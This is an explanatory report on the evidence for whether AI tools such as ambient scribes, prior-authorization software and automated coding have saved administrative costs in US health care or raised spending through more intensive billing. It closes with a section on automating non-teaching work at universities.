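The reply fits what happened in billing. Tseng and colleagues found that electronic records didn't reduce the share of primary care revenue spent on billing, and people still did the writing, coding and checking. An AI agent could read the note, suggest the codes, find the insurer's policy and attach the records.

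Agents also need less cooperation between organizations. The 1996 law worked only where everyone used the same format, and most of the supporting records that insurers request still aren't sent fully electronically. A language model can read a fax or a free-text note, so a hospital can automate its side without waiting for every insurer to change. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to do better than the older tools.

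Medicare is testing part of the idea in six states, where AI reviews requests for a limited set of outpatient services. The system can immediately approve requests that clearly meet the coverage rules, and it passes complicated cases to human clinicians. Friese, whose company takes part, believes AI should never refuse a request. Medicare Advantage plans deny 7% of requests, so under his rule people would still have to handle at least that share, plus the unclear cases they end up approving. These cases are likely to be the slowest and most expensive to handle.

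Chan's objection applies to AI agents as much as to electronic records, because better software doesn't change what hospitals and insurers gain from using it. The case for savings is therefore more convincing for tasks that both sides want finished quickly, such as checking a patient's coverage or matching a payment to a claim, than for disputes over money. Universities have an advantage because when a registrar's office automates its transcript checks, nobody on the other side has a reason to use software to make the work harder.

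## How much administrative work has AI saved in health care so far?

AI has saved some American doctors a modest amount of time on paperwork, but there is little evidence so far that it has made health care cheaper to run. Most studies measure only the time saved. That time saves money only if an organization pays fewer people or treats more patients with the same staff, and if the gain exceeds the price of the software.

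### How ambient scribes work

Researchers have studied the ambient scribe far more closely than any other administrative AI tool. A phone or computer records the conversation between doctor and patient, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then drafts a note in the format of the hospital's electronic record, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Some products also suggest billing codes.

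About 60 of these products were in use by early 2025, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). The institute said their adoption was possibly one of the fastest of any technology in the history of health care. In a survey it cited a year later, every large health system had bought AI tools for documentation. Individual clinicians have adopted AI more slowly. The share using it for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to surveys cited in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

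### How many minutes do scribes save?

Doctors who volunteer for a new tool may differ from those who don't, so the best evidence comes from trials that assign the tool at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) divided 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), into three groups for two months from November 2024. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got Nabla, and the third worked as usual. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians began using a scribe in three waves, in random order.

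The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomized. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, including 1,809 who received an AI scribe, mostly because they had asked for one. The researchers compared changes in working time between those who received a scribe and those who did not, which removes fixed differences between clinicians but not all others. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* used records of about 10,300 past emergency visits to compare those in which the doctor used a scribe with the rest.

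| Study | Who used the scribe | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | UCLA doctors given Nabla | 9.5% less per note |
| Same trial | UCLA doctors given DAX | No significant change |
| Afshar and Baumann | Wisconsin clinicians | 20 minutes less per 8-hour workday |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | All who received a scribe | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of appointments |
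| Same study | Those who used it in at least half their visits | 27 minutes less per 8 hours of appointments |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | Emergency doctors | 73 seconds less per visit |

The 9.5% saved by the software is only about 23 seconds per note. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that Nabla users cut about 41 seconds from each note, while doctors without a scribe cut 18 seconds over the same months. The UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about 30% of visits, and in the five-site study only a third of those who received a scribe used it in at least half their visits. Savings could grow if more doctors used the tools regularly, and the software has improved since these trials.

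Writing notes is also only part of a doctor's computer work. Before they got a scribe, clinicians in the five-site study spent about 7.4 hours in the electronic record for every eight hours of appointments, including 2.7 hours on documentation. Scribes cut documentation time by about 10% but total time in the record by only 13 minutes, or 3%. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest doctors spent some of the saved time checking the drafts or answering patients' messages.

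Evening work fell by only about three minutes per eight hours of appointments, which could easily be chance. In Wisconsin it fell by about 11 minutes a day after the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, and that drop was not statistically significant. A trial at Providence, a health system in the western United States, found a much larger reduction. According to TechTarget, clinicians there saved an average of 2.5 hours a week of after-hours documentation using DAX, the same product that made no measurable difference to note-writing time at UCLA. Such different results suggest that much depends on who uses the tool and how the hospital introduces it.

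### Why does one report say two hours a year?

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's April 2026 report put the saving much lower, at about two hours per physician per year, based on a study of The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's members in Northern California. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (Feldheim, 2025) reports that 7,260 doctors in that study used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits over 63 weeks from October 2023, saving an estimated 15,791 hours. That is 2.2 hours per doctor, or 22 seconds per visit.

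Many of those doctors barely used the software. Kaiser Permanente reports that only 3,447 of them, fewer than half, used it in at least 100 visits, and 100 visits over 63 weeks is fewer than two a week. The top third of users accounted for 89% of all use and saved more than twice as much time per note as the others. By those figures, a doctor in the top third saved about six hours over the 63 weeks.

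Six hours is still far less than the other studies imply. Doctors in the five-site study saved 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. At that rate, a doctor with 20 hours of appointments a week would save 40 minutes a week, or about 31 hours over a 46-week working year. Light use therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it. Older software may explain some of the rest, because Permanente changed suppliers partway through and its heaviest users saved more time with the second product.

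So the two hours are an average over a large rollout in which many doctors tried the scribe but few used it regularly. A regular user probably saves closer to 30 hours a year, which is still only about 1% of working time, based on the 57-hour average week that GAO reports for clinicians.

### Do shorter notes save money?

Most doctors type or dictate their own notes, so an AI scribe saves them time without changing their salaries. The clinic gains financially only if they use that time to see more patients. In the five-site study, clinicians with a scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. If their pay and the clinic's other costs stayed the same, the cost of each visit fell by up to 1.7%, not counting the price of the software.

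Rotenstein and colleagues valued the extra billing at $167 a month per clinician, using Medicare's rates. None of the five health systems required doctors to see more patients in return for the scribe, and some of the $167 may come from higher billing codes rather than extra visits. The researchers didn't subtract the price of the scribes because it varies between hospitals. A clinic that pays more than $167 a month per clinician for scribes would lose money on these figures, unless it gained elsewhere, such as from private insurers' higher rates or fewer resignations.

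Wisconsin's health system did cut its spending, because some of its clinicians already used virtual scribes, people who listen to visits remotely and write the notes. The number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35 after it adopted the AI, and the cost of virtual scribes fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped. The health system cut its budget by $2 million as a result.

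Afshar and Baumann don't say what happened to the other $2.4 million. If it all paid for the AI, and the amounts are yearly, the software cost about $4,300 for each of the 556 clinicians who now have it. That is a guess, but at that price, replacing a $20,000 human scribe would save a lot of money. Giving the software to a doctor who used to type her own notes would add $4,300 to the clinic's costs, compared with about $2,000 a year in extra billing at the five academic systems. Only 12 of the 66 clinicians in the Wisconsin trial had used human scribes before it began.

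Scribes might also save money by keeping doctors in their jobs. The share of Wisconsin clinicians reporting high work exhaustion fell from 56% before the scribes to 35% with them, and the UCLA doctors also reported somewhat less burnout. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that burnout costs $4.6 billion a year through resignations and reduced hours, but said in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether scribes prevent resignations. Less exhaustion matters a good deal to doctors and probably to their patients, but by that estimate even ending burnout altogether would save less than 0.1% of US health spending.

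### Prior authorization

Hospitals use AI in prior authorization to fill in forms, draft medical justifications and write appeals. Insurers use it to sort requests and help their reviewers decide. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute discussed the results with hospital, insurance and technology executives, investors and federal officials. The institute concluded that AI may lower each organization's cost of handling a request but has not lowered the cost for the whole system.

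Several participants described "bot wars," in which automated messages from one side set off automated replies from the other, so each request takes more messages than before. One provider complained that the review queue kept growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions." These are executives' impressions from a private workshop, and nobody has published a count of the messages. But the institute also found no evidence that the average cost per claim, including the price of the AI, has fallen.

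How much AI saves on requests for insurer approval depends largely on why they run into trouble. Some requests meet the insurer's medical rules but lack a document or list the patient under the wrong plan. Software can fix many of these problems before anyone sends the request. Other requests involve a medical disagreement, such as whether a patient needs 18 sessions of physical therapy or 12, and these cost the most to settle. Some newer products check the insurer's rules during the visit, so the doctor would learn then that the insurer will approve 12 sessions immediately and what evidence it wants for the other six.

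The most promising published result comes from Optum Rx, UnitedHealth Group's pharmacy benefit company, which tested automated prior authorization with the Cleveland Clinic and reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. Optum Rx sells the product and measured these results itself.

A 68% fall in this kind of denial also saves a much smaller share of the total work. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. If staff resubmit each denied request once, 100 requests take 110 rounds of work, at about $70 a round for the provider and insurer together. Even if all ten denials were for missing information, preventing 68% of them would leave about 103 rounds, a saving of 6%. The saving would be larger if appeals cost more than ordinary resubmissions, or if the software also made the first round cheaper.

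Federal rules may help with the simple requests. By January 1, 2027, Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other plans must let doctors' software look up the plans' requirements and receive decisions. More than 50 insurers have also promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. Neither measure requires insurers to agree on what counts as necessary care.

### Medicare's test in six states

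On January 1, 2026, Medicare began a test of AI review in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to services prone to waste, including certain nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes.

Use of the services covered by Medicare's prior-authorization pilot fell quickly, according to a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota (Brown University, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Compared with other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% in the first six months and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the program didn't change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026).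 The data come from hospital records and include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone was probably larger.

This saving comes from providing less care, and the program adds paperwork. Doctors in these states used to treat most of these patients without requesting approval, and now they send a request first. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the government calculates the contractors' pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so their pay depends on refusals. However, a clinician must review every denial, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

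Between January and March, Medicare officials wrote to four of WISeR's six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that is critical of the program, obtained the letters by suing the government. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Complaints can't show how common the problems are, and some of them will fade as the contractors gain experience. But WISeR's first six months offer no evidence that AI has reduced the work of prior authorization.

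### Claims, collections and company savings

PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that UnitedHealth Group expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, expects AI to save it about $400 million, partly by automating its revenue cycle.

UnitedHealth had revenue of about $400 billion in 2024 and HCA about $71 billion, so the projected savings equal roughly 0.25% and 0.6% of revenue. They would be a slightly larger share of costs, which are lower than revenue, but still below 1%. McKinsey and Harvard researchers forecast that AI would save hospitals 5% to 11% of their costs and private insurers 7% to 10% within five years. HCA's projected savings are about a tenth of what they forecast for hospitals, and UnitedHealth's are an even smaller fraction of the forecast for insurers.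 Both companies' figures are projections to investors, and PYMNTS doesn't say whether they subtract what the companies spend on AI.

The savings claimed for medical coding are smaller. One company told GAO that its software assigned codes with more than 95% accuracy at a system of five hospitals, whose emergency departments cut their yearly coding costs by more than $1 million. Savings are plausible because hospitals employ people who do only this work. But the figure comes from the seller, and GAO notes that few independent studies have checked how accurate such tools are.

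Hospitals' collections look worse. Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing software and services to hospitals, estimates that hospitals gave up $132 billion in 2025 on claims that insurers refused for good and bills that patients didn't pay (reported in LaPointe, 2026, *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle*). That was nearly 18% more than the year before, although hospitals had increased their budgets for billing and collection technology.

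The figure is weak evidence of whether AI saves administrative work. When a hospital writes off $1,000 that an insurer has refused to pay, the insurer keeps the money whether the hospital's staff spent a minute or an hour on the claim. Kodiak also didn't compare hospitals that had automated more with those that had automated less, so write-offs might have risen even faster without the software.

Kodiak Solutions' earlier analysis, *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* (2026), found that more efficient billing improved cash flow at the 2,300 hospitals that share their data with the company, yet their losses from denials and unpaid bills rose from $38.6 billion to more than $48 billion. In Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* (2026), a Kodiak executive explains that insurers are paying simple claims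 faster while asking for more proof that complicated care was necessary. This is what one would expect if AI speeds up the tasks that hospitals and insurers both want finished but does little to resolve their disputes.

Some of the losses come from patients not paying their share of the bill, rather than from either side's software. Insured patients owed 7.3% of their bills in 2025, up from 6.8%, and paid 42.4% of what they owed, down from 45.1%. The unpaid part therefore rose from about 3.7% of the total bill to 4.2%.

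### Has anyone cut staff?

Most of the savings would have to come from administrative pay, and examples of cuts are rare. The clearest example here is Wisconsin's cut in virtual scribes. Virtual scribes often work for outside companies, some of them abroad, so even this cut might not appear in American hospital employment figures. GAO wrote in July 2026 that AI coding tools could make human coders faster "or replace them entirely," but it listed smaller administrative staffs as an opportunity and gave no figures for jobs already lost.

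National job counts will be slow to show how much administrative work AI has saved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations pools three years of responses, so a sharp fall in medical coding jobs during 2026 would show up only gradually. A fall could also have other causes, such as hospitals moving billing work overseas. A hospital's total spending on billing, including contractors and software, would be a better measure than its number of clerks, but hospitals rarely publish it.

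## Does AI in billing raise health spending?

AI in billing has probably raised US health spending a little. Hospitals bill for more complicated care than they did in 2022, and notes and codes written with AI's help probably explain part of the change, though nobody has measured how much. Estimates of the increase run to a few billion dollars, out of about $5.3 trillion the US spends on health care each year.

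### One visit, two bills

Doctors bill office visits at levels from 1 to 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels. Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a sore knee. The doctor also asks about her diabetes and blood pressure and renews both prescriptions, but types a short note about only the knee. That note supports a level 3 bill of, say, $100. An ambient AI scribe would also include the other two conditions and the prescriptions, and the note would then support a level 4 bill of $140. The doctor does the same work either way but is paid $40 more with the scribe. If the patient owes 20% of the bill, she pays $28 instead of $20.

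The doctor did enough work to bill for a level 4 visit and used to bill too little, so the higher bill is legitimate. But software could also pad the note with conditions that hardly came up, and the bill sent to the insurer would look the same.

A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for admission, can move a hospital stay into a higher-paying group. Human coders have long searched charts for these diagnoses, and software can now search every lab result and note for every patient.

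Insurers lose money on more detailed clinical notes in ordinary private insurance but can gain from them in Medicare Advantage. The government pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded illnesses (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky 2025, *Policy brief*), so taxpayers bear the cost.

### Why both sides keep buying software

A clinic that buys the software collects more than one that doesn't, which gives the insurer a reason to buy its own. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year and bills 4,000 of them at level 4. It spends $15,000 on an AI scribe, which moves another 1,000 visits up from level 3 and brings in $40,000. The insurer spends $5,000 on a program that lowers 1,000 of the clinic's level 4 claims to level 3, a practice called downcoding. The clinic spends $10,000 on appeals and wins half of them, and handling the appeals costs the insurer another $5,000.

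| Compared with the start | Clinic | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic buys the scribe | +$25,000 | −$40,000 |
| Insurer starts downcoding and the clinic appeals | −$5,000 | −$30,000 |
| Clinic drops the scribe and can't support its appeals | −$40,000 | +$35,000 |

In the middle row, the insurer and the clinic are both worse off than at the start. Together they have lost $35,000, all of it spent on software and appeals. But neither can do better by stopping alone. If the insurer stops downcoding, it is back in the first row and loses $40,000 instead of $30,000. If the clinic gives up the scribe, it loses $40,000 instead of $5,000. The figures are invented and leave out the time the scribe saves doctors, but they show how two sensible purchases can make the whole system more expensive. The insurer will try to recover its $30,000 through premiums.

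### What Blue Cross found in its claims

The most detailed data come from insurers, who have an interest in the answer. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analyzed hospital claims for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They included only stays between April 2022 and March 2025 of the kinds that hospitals can bill at more than one level of severity.

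The share of these stays billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

The clearest example was childbirth. Mothers who bleed heavily can develop anemia, a shortage of red blood cells, and doctors often treat serious cases with a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues separated out the hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%.

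| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep-growth hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Steep-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals where diagnoses of bleeding in childbirth grew steeply recorded about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra diagnoses. Actual bleeding is unlikely to have tripled at some hospitals while staying level at others, so most of the change probably comes from how hospitals record it.

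The steep-growth hospitals began at about half the other hospitals' rate, so nearly half of their increase only closed that gap. That part looks like hospitals recording cases they used to miss. The rest, which took their rate to 50% above the others', is harder to defend.

One Blue Cross plan audited patients' charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The auditors, working with the plan's obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. This is the best evidence that some of the new codes are wrong, but the insurer did the audit itself and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

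A second Blue Cross study, from September 2026, compared 2024 and 2025 with 2023. According to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, more intensive billing of hospital stays cost the Blue Cross companies $942 million over the two years, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Anemia diagnoses also rose, without a rise in transfusions.

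### How much of the increase comes from AI?

Insurance claims don't record whether a person or a program chose the billing code. Wennberg and colleagues link the increase to AI based on its timing, its concentration in certain hospitals, and press releases in which hospitals and software companies announced new tools. Digital Health Insights points out that the research doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any.

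The timing only partly fits the idea that AI caused the increase. At the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals, the complex share had reached 54.2% by the end of 2023, so more than half of the increase came before 2024. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline period before hospitals adopted AI on a significant scale.

Coding intensity was also rising under human coders long before language models and ambient scribes. The number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, while the average length of those stays fell, according to a federal inspector general's report quoted in HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*.

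The concentration of the jump in a tenth of hospitals isn't clear evidence that AI caused it either. In a late-2024 survey of 43 non-profit health systems, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes, so if the software alone caused the jump, it would probably have appeared at far more hospitals. How a hospital's billing department works may matter more than whether the hospital has bought AI. Some hospitals probably set their software to look for more diagnoses, while others use it mostly to save typing.

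The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, looked at hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI. Its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives comparative figures for only one of them, where a measure of patients' complexity rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at others in the state. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes a separate analysis by Trilliant Health of six large hospitals and health systems that had announced ambient scribes. Office visits at all six shifted toward higher billing levels between 2018 and 2024, though by different amounts. That period includes 2021, when new rules changed how doctors choose the level of an office visit.

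People in the industry have fewer doubts. After the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop in January 2026, its director, Caroline Pearson, told STAT (2026) that insurers, hospitals and investors there privately agreed it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity." Hospitals had little reason to concede this, which makes their agreement more credible. Software companies also advertise this effect. Wennberg and colleagues list a case study in which, according to its title, AI from a company called SmarterDx found $11.3 million a year for McLaren Health Care. SmarterDx also promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

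### How large are the sums?

The association estimated in March 2026 that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of inpatient spending, and that more aggressive coding with AI may account for at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The two estimates total about $2.3 billion.

Sources differ on what these figures cover. The Becker's article *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions* calls them national projections, while HFMA attributes them to three years of claims from hospitals that Blue Cross plans pay. If they cover the whole country, $2.3 billion is about 0.04% of one year's health spending. If they cover only Blue Cross members, about a third of Americans, the national figure might be three times as large, or 0.13%. The $942 million in the September study comes to less than $5 per member per year.

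Wennberg and colleagues also report that inpatient spending per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024 across plans with about 62 million members. They attribute 1.8 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to coding intensity growing faster than care. Five years at that rate would add about 9% to inpatient spending. McKinsey and Harvard researchers forecast that AI would save hospitals 5% to 11% of their costs over a similar period, so more intensive coding could cost insurers about as much as AI saves hospitals. But the 1.8 points include all growth in coding intensity, not just the part due to AI, and one year of data is a poor basis for a five-year projection.

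### The hospitals' reply

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It says patients really are sicker, because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics. A hospital that stops admitting healthy people for knee replacements will have a sicker mix of inpatients even if nobody's health changes. The association also mentions changes in coding rules.

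These explanations could account for much of the slow rise at most hospitals, but they don't explain the steep rises well. An aging population doesn't make new mothers sicker, and moving simple cases out of hospitals should affect neighboring hospitals in similar ways.

The association's main evidence is a rise of about 5% from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, which it treats as a measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of the payment weights of hospitals' billing groups, so it can't distinguish sicker patients from more intensive coding.

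A better argument for the hospitals is that they used to code too little. Shawn Stack of HFMA says AI tools often find conditions that were already in the record. He adds that doctors treat many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so a patient can have the diagnosis without getting a transfusion. His objection to using transfusions as a test is fair, and the low starting rate at the steep-growth hospitals supports it. But it doesn't explain the audit results, because the audit checked charts against clinical criteria instead of counting transfusions.

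Software companies also say they are correcting years of incomplete notes, and they blame the billing system itself (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

Hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding, which means billing for more complex conditions or care than the facts support. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. That is about 17 times the Blue Cross estimate for hospitals, so the larger sums so far have gone to insurers, though the comparison isn't evidence about whether hospitals' codes are right.

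### The $1,004 case

Many discussions of AI and billing repeat the claim that an AI scribe brings in an extra $1,004 per clinician each month. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's April 2026 report gave that figure for one health system with several hospitals. After the system introduced a scribe, level 5 visits rose 5% and level 4 visits by established patients rose 7%.

According to the report's footnote, the $1,004 figure comes from a January 2026 case study of customers of Suki, which sells an AI scribe. KLAS Research, a firm that rates health care software, produced the study, and Suki distributes it on its website. A seller's case studies tend to feature its most successful customers, so the figure is better read as what a scribe can bring in than as what it usually does.

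The $1,004 is six times the $167 a month found by the study of five academic health systems, which used Medicare's rates. Private insurers' higher rates might close part of the gap, but some of the $167 came from extra visits, which are real care. For every million clinicians using a scribe, $167 a month would add $2 billion a year to spending, and $1,004 a month would add $12 billion. Even the larger sum is about 0.2% of US health spending.

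The institute published a longer report on AI in October 2026, but it seems to contain no new billing data. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, repeats the 5%, the 7% and the $1,004 from April. According to Owens, the report argues that payment incentives reward administrative uses of AI and give clinics little reason to adopt clinical ones. Pennic also writes that claims data reveal an immediate surge in billing once a hospital switches on the software. The institute was more careful in April, when it said that insurers at its workshop had reported an immediate increase and that claims data didn't yet show the full effect.

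### How have insurers responded?

Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level in October 2025 unless the records clearly supported the higher code, according to Dai and colleagues. Aetna Better Health, a group of Medicaid plans, has carried out similar reviews. Other insurers compare each doctor's visit levels with those of peers who have similar patients, or cut payments for certain add-on codes.

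The American Hospital Association complains that these programs often lower a payment without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. If so, the example above understates both the cost of the dispute and the clinic's chance of winning it. The Peterson institute says nobody yet knows how downcoding affects total spending.

Several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew their downcoding policies after doctors objected and state regulators asked questions. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

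Downcoding can also hurt doctors who never used AI. If an insurer lowers high-level claims across the board, a rural practice that still types its notes loses money even though it never gained any from AI. Its shorter notes may also make appeals harder to win. Federal data suggest that hospitals without these tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent.

### Telling accurate codes from inflated ones

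The hardest cases rest on a single lab result. Most patients lose some blood in a major operation, so their red blood cell count falls, and software can find the low count and suggest anemia as a diagnosis. Even when the count is accurate, the national reporting rules allow a secondary condition to be coded only if it affected the patient's care, for example because doctors evaluated, treated or monitored it, or because it lengthened the stay. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a response by coding specialists, accuses Blue Cross of misunderstanding these rules. A nurse who repeated the blood test and watched the patient overnight may have done enough to justify the code, but insurance claims won't necessarily show that care.

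Claims data can therefore raise suspicion but can't confirm or dispel it. Digital Health Insights says that requires a chart-by-chart review. Nobody has published a convincing study of this kind. Such a study would draw random charts from hospitals before and after they adopted AI, and from similar hospitals that didn't, and have independent reviewers assess them without knowing which notes AI wrote.

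Scribes could make such checks easier because they start from a recording. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, which would catch a diagnosis that never came up in the visit. They also want doctors to actively approve each diagnosis, with no option to accept the software's suggestions automatically.

Accurate codes can raise spending too, because insurers set their rates when hospitals recorded fewer diagnoses. Suppose a hospital codes ten births as complicated. They cost the hospital an average of $20,000 each, and the insurer pays that amount. Software then finds mild anemia in the records of ten other mothers. Their births cost the hospital $12,000 each, which is what the insurer had been paying. If the new codes are correct, all 20 births count as complicated, and the insurer's total payment rises from $320,000 to $400,000. The average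 complicated birth now costs the hospital only $16,000, so the old rate is too high.

### A jump or a lasting trend?

If the insurer lowers its rate for complicated births to $16,000, it pays $320,000 again and the increase disappears. A hospital that never bought the software would still receive $12,000 for each of its ten mild cases, but $16,000 instead of $20,000 for each serious one. Dai and colleagues expect that, more generally, early adopters will gain, rates will then fall for everyone, and those who adopt late or not at all will lose.

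Correcting missed diagnoses should raise spending only once at each hospital, because once the records are complete, there are no more diagnoses to add. Coding intensity also has a limit. In the clinic example, moving every level 3 visit to level 4 would raise revenue from $1.16 million to $1.4 million, or about 21%, and further increases from coding would require using level 5.

But a one-time jump at each hospital can look like steady growth nationally for years, because hospitals adopt the software at different times and the software keeps improving. Even without AI, Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level grew for at least five years. When the growth stops, spending stays at the higher level unless payers cut their rates. Private insurers can do this only when they renegotiate contracts, and hospitals with few competitors can refuse the cuts.

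Medicare is better placed because it sets its own prices, and it already reduces payments to Medicare Advantage plans to offset their coding. Its administrator, Mehmet Oz, expects AI to raise costs at first because, as he said in a September 2026 speech reported by Hughes, it will "turbocharge the ability of the current billing systems to work more effectively." This is a prediction, but it matches the evidence from private insurers, and Oz has less reason than they do to blame hospitals.

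The increase in health spending will probably be largest over the next few years, while hospitals are still installing the software and most contracts use the old rates. Optimists expect AI to lower administrative costs during those same years.

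## Could AI reduce the number of non-teaching staff at universities?

AI could probably do much of the work in university finance, personnel and admissions offices, but little published evidence shows that it has removed any posts so far. American universities are cutting non-teaching staff in 2026, and they cite enrollment and money as the reasons. Automating paperwork may or may not reduce the number of people a university employs, depending partly on why it hired so many.

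### Which jobs are mostly paperwork?

Non-academic work accounts for 42% of salaries in the payroll records Kelchen analyzed. The table breaks that share down by function. The last two columns are rough judgments about typical tasks, because payroll records don't show how people spend their day.

| Work | Share of all salaries | Routine part | Part that needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student services, such as admissions, aid and advising | 8.6% | Applications, transcripts, common questions | Counseling, aid appeals, students in trouble |
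| Buildings and grounds | 8.0% | Work orders | Cleaning, repairs |
| Finance and personnel | 5.2% | Invoices, expense claims, payroll changes | Approving spending, staff disputes |
| Computing | 5.1% | Help-desk requests, simple programming | Security, choosing systems |
| General administration | 4.6% | Scheduling, forms, minutes | Management decisions |
| Communications and fundraising | 4.1% | Newsletters, donor research, thank-you letters | Meeting donors |
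| Office jobs held by students | 3.4% | Data entry, simple questions | Staffing a front desk |
| Athletics | 1.9% | Ticket sales, eligibility records | Coaching |
| Research administration | 1.5% | Grant budgets, progress reports | Ethics review, legal responsibility |

Evaluating transcripts is a good example of routine work. When a student transfers with 20 courses, an evaluator looks for the closest equivalent to each one and enters the credits, and most of those decisions repeat earlier ones. EdVisorly sells AI for this task, and Kim (2026) interviews its founder in *3 Questions for EdVisorly's Manny Smith*. Unfamiliar courses may still need a professor's opinion.

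Legal duties limit how far some offices can automate. Federal law lets an aid officer adjust a student's aid after, for example, a parent loses a job, but the officer has to judge each case separately. Software can draft a university's application to experiment on people, but an ethics board still has to vote on it. Advising could be partly automated, since a program can list the courses a student still needs to graduate, which is a large part of many appointments. Students who are thinking of dropping out probably need to talk to a person, as do donors who are considering paying for a building.

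### Why did staff numbers grow?

One explanation for the number of non-teaching staff is regulation. A study commissioned by Vanderbilt University put the cost of compliance across American higher education at $27 billion a year in 2015, or about 4% of what colleges spent in 2020–21. Critics replied that much of this came from accreditation and from rules on federally funded research. If regulation were the main cause, AI should reduce staff, because outside bodies decide how many reports a university files and fewer people could produce them with AI. That would not hold if regulators asked for more reports once they became easy to produce.

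But regulation can't explain all administrative spending. Povich (2024), in *Critics Say Public Universities are Spending Too Much Outside the Classroom*, gives figures from the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a conservative-leaning group. Administration cost $2,450 per student at Tennessee's public four-year universities and $4,982 at New Jersey's. Both states have fairly large university systems and follow the same federal rules. Higher wages and state rules in New Jersey may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

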